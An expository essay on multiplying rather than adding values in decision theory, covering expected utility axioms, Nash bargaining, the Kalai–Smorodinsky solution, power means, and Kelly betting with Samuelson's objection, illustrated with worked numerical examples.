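# Multiplying values instead of adding them: Nash products, Kelly betting and geometric expectations

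## What is the difference between adding values and multiplying them?

Decision theory studies how agents should choose, given what they believe and what they value. Many choices serve several values at once. A parent may weigh the wishes of two children, and one person may care about both income and free time. To rank the options, the chooser needs to score how well each option serves each value. These scores are called component utilities. The chooser also needs a rule for combining them into one number for each option.

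The standard additive rule is to weight each component and choose the option with the largest weighted sum. Rival rules multiply the components, using the weights as exponents. With equal weights, component utilities of 5 and 5 have the same sum as 9 and 1 but a larger product (25 compared with 9). Multiplying favours balance because one small factor greatly reduces the whole product.

Multiplying values is an old idea. Daniel Bernoulli (1954) valued gambles by a kind of multiplication in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738. In 1950, John Nash derived a theory of bargaining from a short list of axioms. The theory selects the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains. Kelly betting, a method for deciding how much of one's money to stake on a favourable wager, multiplies wealth across the possible outcomes. In the essay series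 *Geometric Rationality*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2022) grouped these and some related methods under that name.

### Putting numbers on preferences

A ranking of options doesn't measure the distances between them, but lotteries can. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller whose favourite holiday is Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The traveller is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities, and the odds are adjusted until the traveller has no preference. If that happens when the lottery gives Cardiff a 3/4 chance, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the traveller's scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so its utility is 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

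This calculation assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Here that is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. We could equally well put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would put Bangkok at 4. Preferences determine everything about a utility function except its zero and its unit. The textbook chapter *Preference* compares this to everyday temperature scales. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" means nothing on such a scale. Gaps can still be compared, because the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and this is also true when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit.

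When the utilities belong to different people, adding them requires an extra decision about how many of one person's units equal one of the other's, because their preferences don't show whose gain is larger. Two travellers may agree about every holiday and every lottery, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

A product needs no such exchange rate. Doubling all of Alice's utilities multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ranking of the options stays the same. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an introduction from December 2025, gives the example of Alice being paid in dollars and Bob in yen. The product is then in dollar-yen, but the option with the most dollar-yen is the same at any exchange rate. A product does need a zero point for each component, the level from which its gains are counted. Adding 10 to all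 of Alice's utilities raises every option's sum equally, which leaves the ranking by sums unchanged, but it can reorder the products.

### The four axioms of expected utility

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified valuing lotteries by expected utility. They derived this rule from four conditions on preferences, the VNM axioms.

*Completeness* requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner who can neither choose between two dishes nor call them a tie violates this axiom. It is easy to accept when the options are of the same kind, such as investment portfolios, and harder when one option teaches two people to read and the other lets two people live to sixty.

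*Transitivity* requires that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. *Preference* gives the example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to the mountains because the mountains frighten him, staying home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains to staying home because staying home would be cowardly. In what philosophers call a money pump, a travel agent could offer Maurice a series of swaps, each for an option he prefers, charge a small fee for a swap, and leave him with his original holiday and less money.

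*Continuity* requires that, for any bad, middling and good option, some lottery between the bad and the good one is exactly as attractive as the middling one. Many people say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill, and so accept a minute chance of being killed by a car.

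*Independence* requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should still press the tea button on a faulty machine that dispenses plain hot water one time in ten, whichever button is pressed. The hot water is equally likely either way, so it gives no reason to switch.

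People often violate independence when money is at stake. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the early 1950s, and one version uses a draw from 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, so people choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now take the $2,500 gamble. Within each choice, the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so by independence they should not affect the decision, and no utility function for money fits both answers. Theorists disagree about whether the mistake lies in people's choices or in the axiom.

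Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists whose expectation the agent maximises. That function is unique apart from its zero and unit. (Bargaining theory has a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is about removing unchosen options from a menu. It is a different condition, although *Preference* and some other texts give the lottery axiom that longer name.)

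### Two kinds of average

The probability-weighted sum in expected utility is an arithmetic expectation. For values x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … it is

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

The geometric expectation puts multiplication in place of addition, and powers in place of multiplication:

x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × …

The values must not be negative. With two equally likely values it is the square root of their product, the ordinary geometric mean.

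In Bernoulli's own example, two players each own 100 ducats and stake 50 on a fair game, so each will end with either 50 or 150. The arithmetic mean of these outcomes is 100, so by that measure the players neither gain nor lose by playing. The geometric mean is √(50 × 150), a little under 87, and Bernoulli concluded that both players should count the game as a loss of more than 13 ducats. A player who began with 200 ducats and staked the same 50 would lose only about 6 by this measure, because the stake is a smaller share of the fortune.

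The geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and for two numbers the proof takes one line. The square of the arithmetic mean minus the square of the geometric mean is

((x + y)/2)² − xy = ((x − y)/2)²

The right-hand side is a square, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only when x and y are equal. For 50 and 150, the equation becomes 10,000 − 7,500 = 2,500. If the sum of two numbers is fixed, their geometric mean falls as they move further apart, and it is zero if one of them is zero, however large the other is.

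Logarithms connect the two averages. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and an exponent comes down as a multiplier:

ln(aʷ × b¹⁻ʷ) = w ln a + (1 − w) ln b

A logarithm also rises whenever the number inside it rises, so the option with the largest product always has the largest sum of logarithms. Maximising a geometric expectation is therefore the same as maximising an expected logarithm. Bernoulli reached the geometric mean through logarithms, by assuming that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, so that a ducat adds twice as much utility for someone with half the fortune. When these small gains are added up, utility grows as the logarithm of wealth, and the expected utility, converted back into ducats, is the geometric expectation.

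### Splitting $100

Suppose Alice and Bob share $100, and each values money linearly, so every dollar counts as much as the one before. Alice receives x dollars and Bob receives 100 − x. Her weight is w, his is 1 − w, and each person's zero point is receiving nothing.

Under the additive rule the score of a split is

wx + (1 − w)(100 − x) = 100(1 − w) + (2w − 1)x

This is a straight line in x. If w is above one half, the line slopes upward and the best split gives Alice everything. If w is below one half, the best split gives Bob everything. If w is exactly one half, the line is flat and all splits are equally good. Therefore, no choice of weights makes a compromise better than both extremes.

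Under the product rule the score is xʷ × (100 − x)¹⁻ʷ. Its logarithm, w ln x + (1 − w) ln(100 − x), is easier to maximise. The slope of the logarithm is w/x − (1 − w)/(100 − x), which is zero when

w(100 − x) = (1 − w)x, that is, when x = 100w

The money divides in proportion to the weights. Equal weights give $50 each, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give $70 and $30.

| Alice, Bob | Sum, equal weights | Product, equal weights | Sum, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Product, weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
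|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100, $0 | 50 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| $90, $10 | 50 | 30 | 66 | 46.6 |
| $70, $30 | 50 | 45.8 | 58 | 54.3 |
| $50, $50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| $0, $100 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The rules also respond differently to changes in weights and units. If Alice's weight rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the additive rule moves the whole $100 from Bob to Alice, while the product rule shifts only $2. If the weights are equal but Bob's money is counted in cents, the additive rule gives him everything because his numbers are a hundred times larger, while the product rule still gives each of them $50. The product rule does depend on the zero points, however. If Alice's is lowered by $20, so that her factor becomes x + 20, the product peaks where she receives $40.

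The reason is visible on a graph with Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical one. If the two may leave some money unspent, the possible results fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100). Its sloping edge is the Pareto frontier, the set of options at which neither person can gain unless the other loses. Both rules pick points on this edge. Results with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. As the sum increases, this line moves outward and last touches the triangle at a corner or, if it is parallel to the sloping edge, along that whole edge. Results with the same product lie on a curve that bends in toward the origin and never meets the axes. As the product increases, this curve also moves outward, and it last touches the triangle at a single point partway along the sloping edge.

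Much of the contrast depends on the frontier being straight. If each person's utility is the square root of the money they receive, the frontier curves outward, and the additive rule can choose a point in the middle. Equal weights then give an even split under either rule. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, Alice gets about $84 under the additive rule and $70 under the product rule. If utility is the logarithm of money, adding utilities gives exactly the same split as multiplying dollars, by the identity above. A defender of adding can therefore argue that a preference for balance belongs in the individual utilities, and that adding those utilities will then account for it.

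That reply works less well for lotteries. Suppose the money is replaced by a single hat, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other person, and Alice gets it with probability p. The expected utilities are p and 1 − p, which give the same straight frontier as the $100 did. An expected-utility maximiser never needs to toss a coin here because, as *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains, the expected utility of a mixture is an average of the expected utilities of its ingredients, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The Nash product with equal weights multiplies the two people's expected utilities, giving p(1 − p). This is highest at a fair coin toss, where it equals 1/4, and zero if either person is certain to get the hat.

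Bernoulli took the logarithm of each outcome and then the expectation, which is ordinary expected utility with a particular utility function. An agent that maximises the Nash product takes the expectation of each component first and then the logarithm, so it can strictly prefer the coin toss to both of its results, which no expected-utility maximiser can do. This raises three questions. The first is whether multiplying values is a coherent way to choose, given that it needs zero points that preferences do not determine. The second is which of the VNM axioms it breaks, and whether breaking them is a mistake. The third is whether an agent able to examine and rewrite its own way of choosing would keep such a rule or replace it with a weighted sum.

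## Why does bargaining theory multiply the parties' gains?

The best-known justification for multiplying values comes from bargaining theory, partly because a negotiation has a natural zero point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way, as an employer and a trade union can. Neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. He asked how much the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each of them, assuming that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes.

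Nash gave each of the two bargainers a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, scaled so that failing to agree has utility 0. Every possible agreement is then a point on a graph, with one person's utility on each axis. The two may also agree to a lottery, such as a coin toss between two agreements, and each values a lottery at its expected utility. So if two points are available, every point on the straight line between them is too, which makes the set of available points convex. A solution to the bargaining problem is a rule that picks one point from every such set.

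### Nash's four conditions

Nash did not start from the product. He started from conditions that any reasonable solution should meet.

*Pareto optimality* rules out an agreement if another one would make both parties better off. Each party wants as much utility as possible, so they would not settle for the worse agreement.

*Symmetry* requires that the two people get equal utility whenever swapping them leaves the set of possible agreements unchanged. This reflects the assumption that they are equally skilled at bargaining.

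*Invariance* requires that the agreement stay the same if we change the unit or the zero of either person's utility function, since preferences determine neither. Nash built this into the set-up. Later writers, including Kıbrıs (2008) in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, list it as a separate condition.

Under *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, if the set of possible agreements shrinks but still includes the one the parties would have chosen, they should still choose it. Nash defended this by imagining that the two first promise each other not to pursue any bargain outside the smaller set. If they already regard an agreement inside it as fair, the promise rules out nothing they would have chosen, so it should not change the result.

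This last condition differs from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which Nash's paper also contains. Nash applies the independence axiom to each person's own preferences to construct their utility functions. None of the four conditions requires the pair's joint choices to satisfy that axiom.

### Why only the product meets them

Let N be the available point with the largest product of gains. N is unique, because the point halfway between any two tied points would have a larger product. By invariance, we can choose the parties' units of utility so that N is (1, 1).

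Now suppose that some available point (a, b) had a sum greater than 2. The parties could hold a lottery that gives (a, b) with a small probability t and N otherwise. The product of their expected utilities would be

(1 + t(a − 1)) × (1 + t(b − 1)) = 1 + t(a + b − 2) + t²(a − 1)(b − 1)

The middle term on the right is positive, and for small enough t it outweighs the last term, which shrinks with the square of t. The product would then exceed 1, which contradicts the choice of N. So every available point lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2.

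Next, we can draw a large square with one side along this line, symmetric about the diagonal u₁ = u₂ and big enough to enclose every available point. If the parties could reach any point in the square, symmetry would put their agreement on the diagonal, and Pareto optimality would put it at the highest point there, which is (1, 1). The real set of agreements lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) is also the solution to the real problem.

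The converse is simpler, and the lecture notes *Bargaining* prove it condition by condition. For instance, the option with the largest product still has it after other options are removed.

Nash's example is a trade without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Under the values Nash assigns to the items, the product of the gains is largest when Bill keeps only the box and Jack keeps only the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. A rule that maximized the sum of the gains would leave the ball with Bill, because he values it at 2 and Jack values it at 1. The gains would then be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum (18 compared with 17) but a smaller product (56).

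The disagreement disappears if these numbers are amounts of money and the two can also pay each other. Maximising the product then means maximising the sum and dividing it equally, so they make the trade with the largest total gain, 18, and use a payment to give each of them 9.

### When one party's utility curves

Suppose that Alice and Bob again share $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Alice still values money linearly, but Bob's utility is the square root of the dollars he receives. He is therefore averse to risk: he finds $25 for certain exactly as good as a coin toss for $100. If Alice receives x dollars, the product is x × √(100 − x), and its logarithm is

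ln x + ½ ln(100 − x)

The slope of the product's logarithm is 1/x − 1/(2(100 − x)), which is zero when 2(100 − x) = x, so Alice gets $66.67 and Bob gets $33.33. Multiplying Bob's utility function by 10 doesn't change the preferences it represents or the split that maximizes the product, but it does change the split that maximizes the sum.

| Bob's utility for y dollars | Largest sum: Alice, Bob | Largest product: Alice, Bob |
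|---|---|---|
| √y | $99.75, $0.25 | $66.67, $33.33 |
| 10√y | $75, $25 | $66.67, $33.33 |
| 20√y | $0, $100 | $66.67, $33.33 |

No fact about Bob's preferences favours one row over another, so the additive rule again needs an exchange rate from elsewhere.

The product avoids that problem, but it gives Bob less money because he dislikes risk. Kıbrıs works through the same case as a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, and reports that, in general, one party's payoff rises as the other becomes more risk-averse. The rule is plausible as a prediction about bargaining, since someone who fears a breakdown in the talks will settle for less. It is harder to defend as advice to an arbitrator, because Bob's caution about gambles does not seem to be a reason for giving him a smaller share.

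If the parties differ in bargaining power, symmetry is no longer a reasonable condition. Dropping it and keeping the other three leaves the weighted Nash rules, which maximise

(u₁ − d₁)ʷ × (u₂ − d₂)¹⁻ʷ

where d₁ and d₂ are the parties' utilities if they fail to agree and w is the first party's share of the bargaining power. In the square-root case this gives Alice 200w/(1 + w) dollars. An even division of the money therefore requires a weight of 1/3 for Alice and 2/3 for Bob.

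Theorists have also derived the product without Nash's exact list of conditions. According to *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014), Alvin Roth showed in 1977 that one can replace Pareto optimality with the condition that both parties gain something. Nash also derived the product in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), by modelling the steps of a negotiation as a game in which each player acts alone. Border and Segal (1997), in *Preferences over solutions to the bargaining problem*, asked which solution bargainers would choose if they had preferences among solutions. Under one set of axioms the bargainers prefer Nash's to any other, but under a second set they prefer a different one. The product therefore doesn't depend on a single list of conditions, though other reasonable-looking lists lead to different solutions.

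### From a single bargain to a ranking

A bargaining solution picks one option from each set, but an agent or a society that wants to compare any two options needs a complete ranking. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura derived one in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979). They measured people's gains from a state that is among the worst imaginable for everybody, and adapted the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow had placed on social choice. The ranking must place one option above another if everyone prefers it, treat people alike and vary continuously. It must also compare two options using only people's preferences over lotteries among those options and the worst state. The only ranking that meets these conditions orders options by the product of people's gains over the worst state.

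A related result assumes that each person's utility is measured on a ratio scale, which has a meaningful zero but no natural unit. Mass is an example, since we can measure it in kilograms or pounds. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, identified all the continuous rankings that stay the same when we change each person's unit separately and that prefer an option if everybody gains from it. When all utilities are positive, the only such rankings are those that compare options by the product of the utilities, each raised to some fixed power.

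Multiplying a person's utility by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm. If each person's unit is arbitrary, the ranking must therefore stay the same however far we shift each person's logarithms. A continuous ranking with this property has to use a weighted sum of the logarithms, which gives the same order as a weighted product of the utilities. If instead units are comparable but everyone's zero is arbitrary, the ranking must stay the same when we shift the utilities themselves, so it has to use a weighted sum of the utilities. The choice between multiplying and adding therefore depends partly on whether the zeros or the units of the utilities are meaningful.

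The result depends on the utilities being positive. A single 0 makes the whole product 0, so the ranking treats (0, 1) and (0, 100) as equally good. Weymark and Tsui found that, once zeros are allowed, no continuous ranking of this kind can always count it as an improvement when some people gain and nobody loses. Below zero, the product stops making sense, because losses of 2 and 3 multiply to a positive 6. When utilities can be positive or negative, the only rankings left are dictatorships, which follow one person's utility alone. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof. The ratio-scale argument therefore supports the product only if no option puts anyone below their zero point.

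### Between the sum and the minimum

The sum and the product also belong to a single family, which Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, derives from three conditions on continuous rankings that treat people alike. People whom a choice leaves unaffected should not influence it. Multiplying everyone's utility by the same number should make no difference. And a transfer of utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, if it narrows the gap between them, should never make things worse. The rankings that remain are those given by the power means

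((u₁ʳ + u₂ʳ + … + uₙʳ)/n)^(1/r)

with r no greater than 1. At r = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks options as the sum does. As r approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does. As r falls towards minus infinity it approaches the smallest utility, so that only the worst-off person counts (the exact limit uses the next worst-off to break ties, and so on). For utilities of 9 and 1, the mean is 5 at r = 1, 4 at r = ½, 3 at r = 0 and 1.8 at r = −1, and it approaches 1 at the far end. The product is one point on a continuous scale of concern for the worse-off. What distinguishes it is that it alone ignores changes in each person's unit separately.

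Moulin compares the three rules in a workplace that must divide radio time between five stations. Suppose each worker likes exactly one station. Maximizing the sum then gives all the time to the most popular station. Maximizing the minimum gives every station a fifth of the time, even if one has fifty fans and another has two. Maximizing the product gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans.

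A second version has five workers. One likes only station A and another likes only station B. The other three each like a different pair of stations from C, D and E, so each of those stations has two fans. Maximizing the sum means never playing A or B. Maximizing the minimum gives A and B 2/7 of the time each and the other stations 1/7 each, so everyone enjoys the radio for 2/7 of the day. Maximizing the product gives every station 1/5 of the time, so the three flexible workers hear music they like 40 percent of the time and the other two 20 percent.

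Moulin finds the product's compromise sensible for tastes in music, but not for every problem. If five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, Moulin thinks the rescuer should go to the boat with the most people, which maximizes the sum. If the workers are far from home and each station carries news of one worker's town, giving the stations equal time, which maximizes the minimum, seems right.

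Garrabrant found a closer connection between the three rules. We can always rescale people's utilities so that the Nash solution also maximises both the sum and the minimum. The proof works for any number of people, with positive weights p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. Assume that the set of options is convex and everyone can gain at once. Let N be the option that maximises the weighted product, and choose each person's unit so that everyone's utility at N is 1.

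To see that N has the largest weighted sum, suppose that some option B gives people utilities b₁, b₂, … with a weighted sum of 1 + ε, where ε is positive. Consider a lottery that gives B with probability t and N otherwise. The weighted sum of the logarithms of people's expected utilities is

p₁ ln(1 + t(b₁ − 1)) + p₂ ln(1 + t(b₂ − 1)) + …

At t = 0 the slope of this expression is p₁(b₁ − 1) + p₂(b₂ − 1) + …, which equals ε. A small chance of B would therefore increase the product, which is impossible because N maximises it. So no option has a weighted sum above 1.

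N therefore also has the largest minimum, because an option that gave everyone more than 1 would have a weighted sum above 1, which we have just ruled out.

In the square-root case, for example, the Nash solution gives Alice a utility of 66.67 and Bob a utility of √33.33, or about 5.77. If we multiply Bob's utility by 11.55, both have a utility of 66.67. On that scale, giving Alice $66.67 and Bob $33.33 produces both the largest sum of utilities and the largest minimum utility.

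Garrabrant first stated that the Nash solution was almost the only option with this property, then corrected the claim in a discussion with readers. With three or more people, there can be many others. Suppose that Alice and Bob share $100, Carol receives a separate $100 whatever they do, and all three value money linearly. We can measure Carol's utility in units so large that hers is the smallest under both a $90–$10 split and a $50–$50 split. Both splits then maximise the minimum utility and, with equal weights, the sum, but only the even split maximises the product.

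The solution is unique again if we also require everyone to end up with the same utility. Suppose option E has the largest weighted sum and gives everyone a utility of 1 after rescaling. For any other option, the weighted average of the logarithms of the utilities is at most the logarithm of their weighted average, which is at most ln 1 = 0. Since E achieves 0, it maximises the product, and the product has only one maximum.

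The theorem doesn't show that the rescaled utilities measure anything, even though it makes the Nash solution look like a reconciliation of two opposed moral views. We choose the scales after finding the solution, and a different set of options generally requires different scales. Someone who believes that Alice's and Bob's well-being can be compared directly has no reason to accept the comparison these scales imply.

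### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

Most disputes about Nash's conditions concern independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) explains that removing options can shift the balance of power between the parties, but the condition requires the outcome to stay the same if the original agreement is still possible.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives the main rival to Nash's solution from four axioms. It keeps Pareto optimality, symmetry and invariance, but replaces the disputed condition with individual monotonicity. Suppose the most Alice could get stays the same and, for each level of utility she might demand, the most Bob could get is at least as high as before. Individual monotonicity requires that Bob not end up worse off.

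Maximizing the product can violate this. Suppose the possible agreements are (100, 0), (75, 75) and (0, 100), with Alice's utility first, together with lotteries among them and anything worse for both. The product is largest at (75, 75), where it is 5,625. If (100, 70) also becomes possible, then whatever utility Alice demands, Bob can have at least as much as before, and usually more. But the product is now largest at (100, 70), where it is 7,000, so Bob's utility drops from 75 to 70.

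The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most they could gain without pushing the other below the zero point. In this example, both could get at most 100 before and after the change, so both start with 75 and rise to about 76.9, which they can reach with a lottery between (0, 100) and (100, 70). In the square-root case, the solution gives Alice $61.80 and Bob $38.20, so each gets about 62 percent of the utility they would get from the whole $100.

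An example from Moulin makes the objection to the product more concrete. Two people each have 20 hours to divide between growing corn and leisure, and each one's utility is the smaller of their corn and their hours of leisure. When they are equally productive, both reach 10. If one becomes twice as productive, maximizing the product keeps that person at 10 and raises the other to 15, so the more talented worker gains nothing. Maximizing the sum leaves the talented worker worse off, with about 6.7, and gives the other 20. Each could reach at most 20, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both of them 12.

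The protection has limits. In another of Moulin's cases, Jones and Smith use two goods in different proportions, and both start with a utility of 8. Extra supply of one good then raises the most that Jones could get from 12 to 24 and leaves Smith's maximum at 12. Both the product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raise Jones's utility to 12 but cut Smith's to 6. Individual monotonicity doesn't apply to Smith because Jones's maximum has changed.

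The rule also becomes more complicated with three or more parties. If Alice and Bob must share one prize while Carol can have a full prize of her own, giving all three the same fraction means giving each half, which wastes half of Carol's prize. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, fixed this by first making the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Alice and Bob still get half each, but Carol gets her whole prize.

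The two solutions differ most on whether options that nobody chooses should matter. Moulin tests this with 10 grams each of two vitamins, which Ann and Bob need to produce a compound in their bodies. At first, both appear to get one unit of the compound from each gram of either vitamin, and the fair result is 10 units each. Then tests show that Bob gets only half a unit from each gram of the second vitamin. They can still have 10 units each if Bob takes all of the first vitamin and Ann takes all of the second, and maximizing the product still gives this division. But the most Bob could produce has fallen from 20 units to 15, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 11.4 units to Ann and 8.6 to Bob.

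Moulin finds that unattractive when the vitamins meet a need, since Bob loses out because of a weakness that the original division had avoided. He finds it more reasonable if the goods are free restaurant meals and Bob simply enjoys one of the restaurants less. Nalebuff (2019) points out that each side in a negotiation can pick the axioms that favour its own position, so the parties may not be neutral judges of such questions.

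For a single agent with several values, the case against independence of irrelevant alternatives is weaker. The objection was that losing options can weaken a party's bargaining position, but a person's wish for free time may not have a bargaining position against the same person's wish for income. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also provides no fixed ranking of options. In the vitamin case, 10 units each and the division into 11.4 and 8.6 are both possible before and after the tests, yet the solution selects the first before the tests and the second after them. An agent using it would have to know all the other available options before choosing between two, whereas an agent using the product needs to know only those two and the zero points.

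## Does the success of Kelly betting show that geometric averages are the right ones?

Nash's theory multiplies the gains of different people, while Kelly betting multiplies the amounts of wealth one person would have under each outcome of a bet. Admirers of Kelly betting can point to its results. The mathematician Edward Thorp used it to size bets at blackjack, and *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports that hedge funds, bank trading departments and sports bettors use it too. If a geometric average serves them well, it might seem right for other choices too.

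Kelly betting began in communication theory. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before the bookmakers do. The wire is noisy, so some of the results are wrong. Kelly asked how much the gambler should bet on each message.

### Deriving the 20 percent stake

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a bettor with $100 can bet on it repeatedly at even odds. Betting everything on heads each time maximises expected wealth, which grows by 20 percent a bet and reaches $619 after ten bets. But all of that expectation comes from the roughly 0.6 percent chance (0.6¹⁰) of ten heads in a row, which would leave the bettor with $102,400, because a single tails leaves the bettor with nothing.

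Now suppose the bettor always stakes a fraction f of current wealth. After W wins and L losses, the $100 has become

100 × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

In a long series about 60 percent of the bets win, so the typical growth factor for each bet is

(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

This is the geometric expectation of the factor by which a single bet multiplies the bettor's wealth. The slope of its logarithm is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero when f = 0.2. The Kelly stake is therefore 20 percent of current wealth, and the growth factor is 1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4, or about 1.02.

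| Stake | Typical growth per bet | Median wealth after 100 bets | Expected wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $450 | $724 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $749 | $5,050 |
| 30% | 1.5% | $437 | $33,930 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $78 | $219,976 |
| 100% | −100% | $0 | $8.3 billion |

A larger stake always raises expected wealth, but above 20 percent it also lowers median wealth. At stakes above about 39 percent, the bettor's wealth shrinks towards zero in the long run, even though every bet is favourable.

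Kelly also solved the problem for bets with many possible outcomes. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should spread the whole fortune over the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, whatever the odds. For the coin, that means $60 on heads and $40 on tails. The two bets partly cancel, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads.

### What the long-run theorems prove

Kelly showed that a gambler who always stakes the growth-maximising fraction will, with probability one, eventually get permanently ahead of a gambler who always stakes some other fraction. "With probability one" allows for exceptions such as an endless run of tails, whose probability is zero.

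Kelly left open whether a gambler could do better by varying the fraction. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman extended the comparison to all strategies, including those that change the stake after each result. He proved that, under a technical condition on the game, no strategy has a shorter expected time than Kelly's to reach a target fortune as the target grows. He also proved that if a rival strategy falls behind Kelly's in expected logarithmic growth by a total that increases without bound, the rival's fortune becomes a vanishing fraction of the Kelly bettor's.

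These theorems assume that the bets are independent, that the bettor knows the probabilities, that money is infinitely divisible and that the bettor can stake past winnings. Kelly showed why the last assumption matters with the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. His winnings add up instead of compounding, so Kelly's advice is to put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value. The case for the geometric average thus depends on whether the gambler can reinvest his winnings, even when the odds are the same.

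The theorems also establish little about any fixed number of bets. Someone who has one bet left and needs to double their money has a 60 percent chance if they stake everything and no chance if they stake 20 percent. Even when the Kelly bettor is certain to get ahead eventually, it can take many bets. With this coin, a bettor who stakes 20 percent needs roughly 1,000 bets to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead of one who stakes 10 percent. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the wait can be very long for risky business ventures, although a moderate number of plays can be enough when risk is low.

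### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the theorems but denied that they settle how anyone should bet. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson 2011, first published in 1971), he agreed that someone who maximises the geometric mean is virtually certain to end a long sequence with more wealth, and so with more utility. But a strategy that nearly always finishes ahead may still have lower expected utility, which also depends on how far ahead or behind it finishes. Samuelson showed that for any utility function that is a power of wealth, the Kelly strategy is suboptimal however long the sequence lasts, and never becomes a good approximation to the optimal strategy.

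The coin shows how this can happen. Suppose a bettor's utility is the square root of wealth. The square root of a product is the product of the square roots, so the best stake is the same fraction of current wealth however many bets remain. That fraction is 5/13, or about 38 percent. A Kelly bettor has an 82 percent chance of being richer than this bettor after 100 bets, and about a 99.9 percent chance after 1,000. Yet the square-root bettor would value 100 bets at the Kelly stake the same as a certain $1,979, and 100 bets at the 38 percent stake the same as a certain $5,050. For 1,000 bets, the second amount is more than 11,000 times the first. As the sequence gets longer, the Kelly strategy becomes more likely to finish ahead but a worse choice by this bettor's own values.

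Someone who cares only about expected wealth should therefore stake everything each time, whether there will be one bet or a thousand. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* makes this point against people who claim that the Kelly strategy maximises average wealth over enough bets. Bettors who are more cautious than a Kelly bettor should stake less. For example, someone whose utility is −1/wealth should stake about 10 percent on this coin, half the Kelly stake.

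Kelly anticipated part of the objection. He conceded that if the game stops after a known number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke and being rich. For an endless game, he held that the logarithm enters only because logarithms add up over repeated bets and so obey the law of large numbers, not because of how the gambler values money. That explains why the Kelly bettor gets ahead, but not why a bettor who would accept a small chance of falling behind in exchange for a large enough gain should put getting ahead first.

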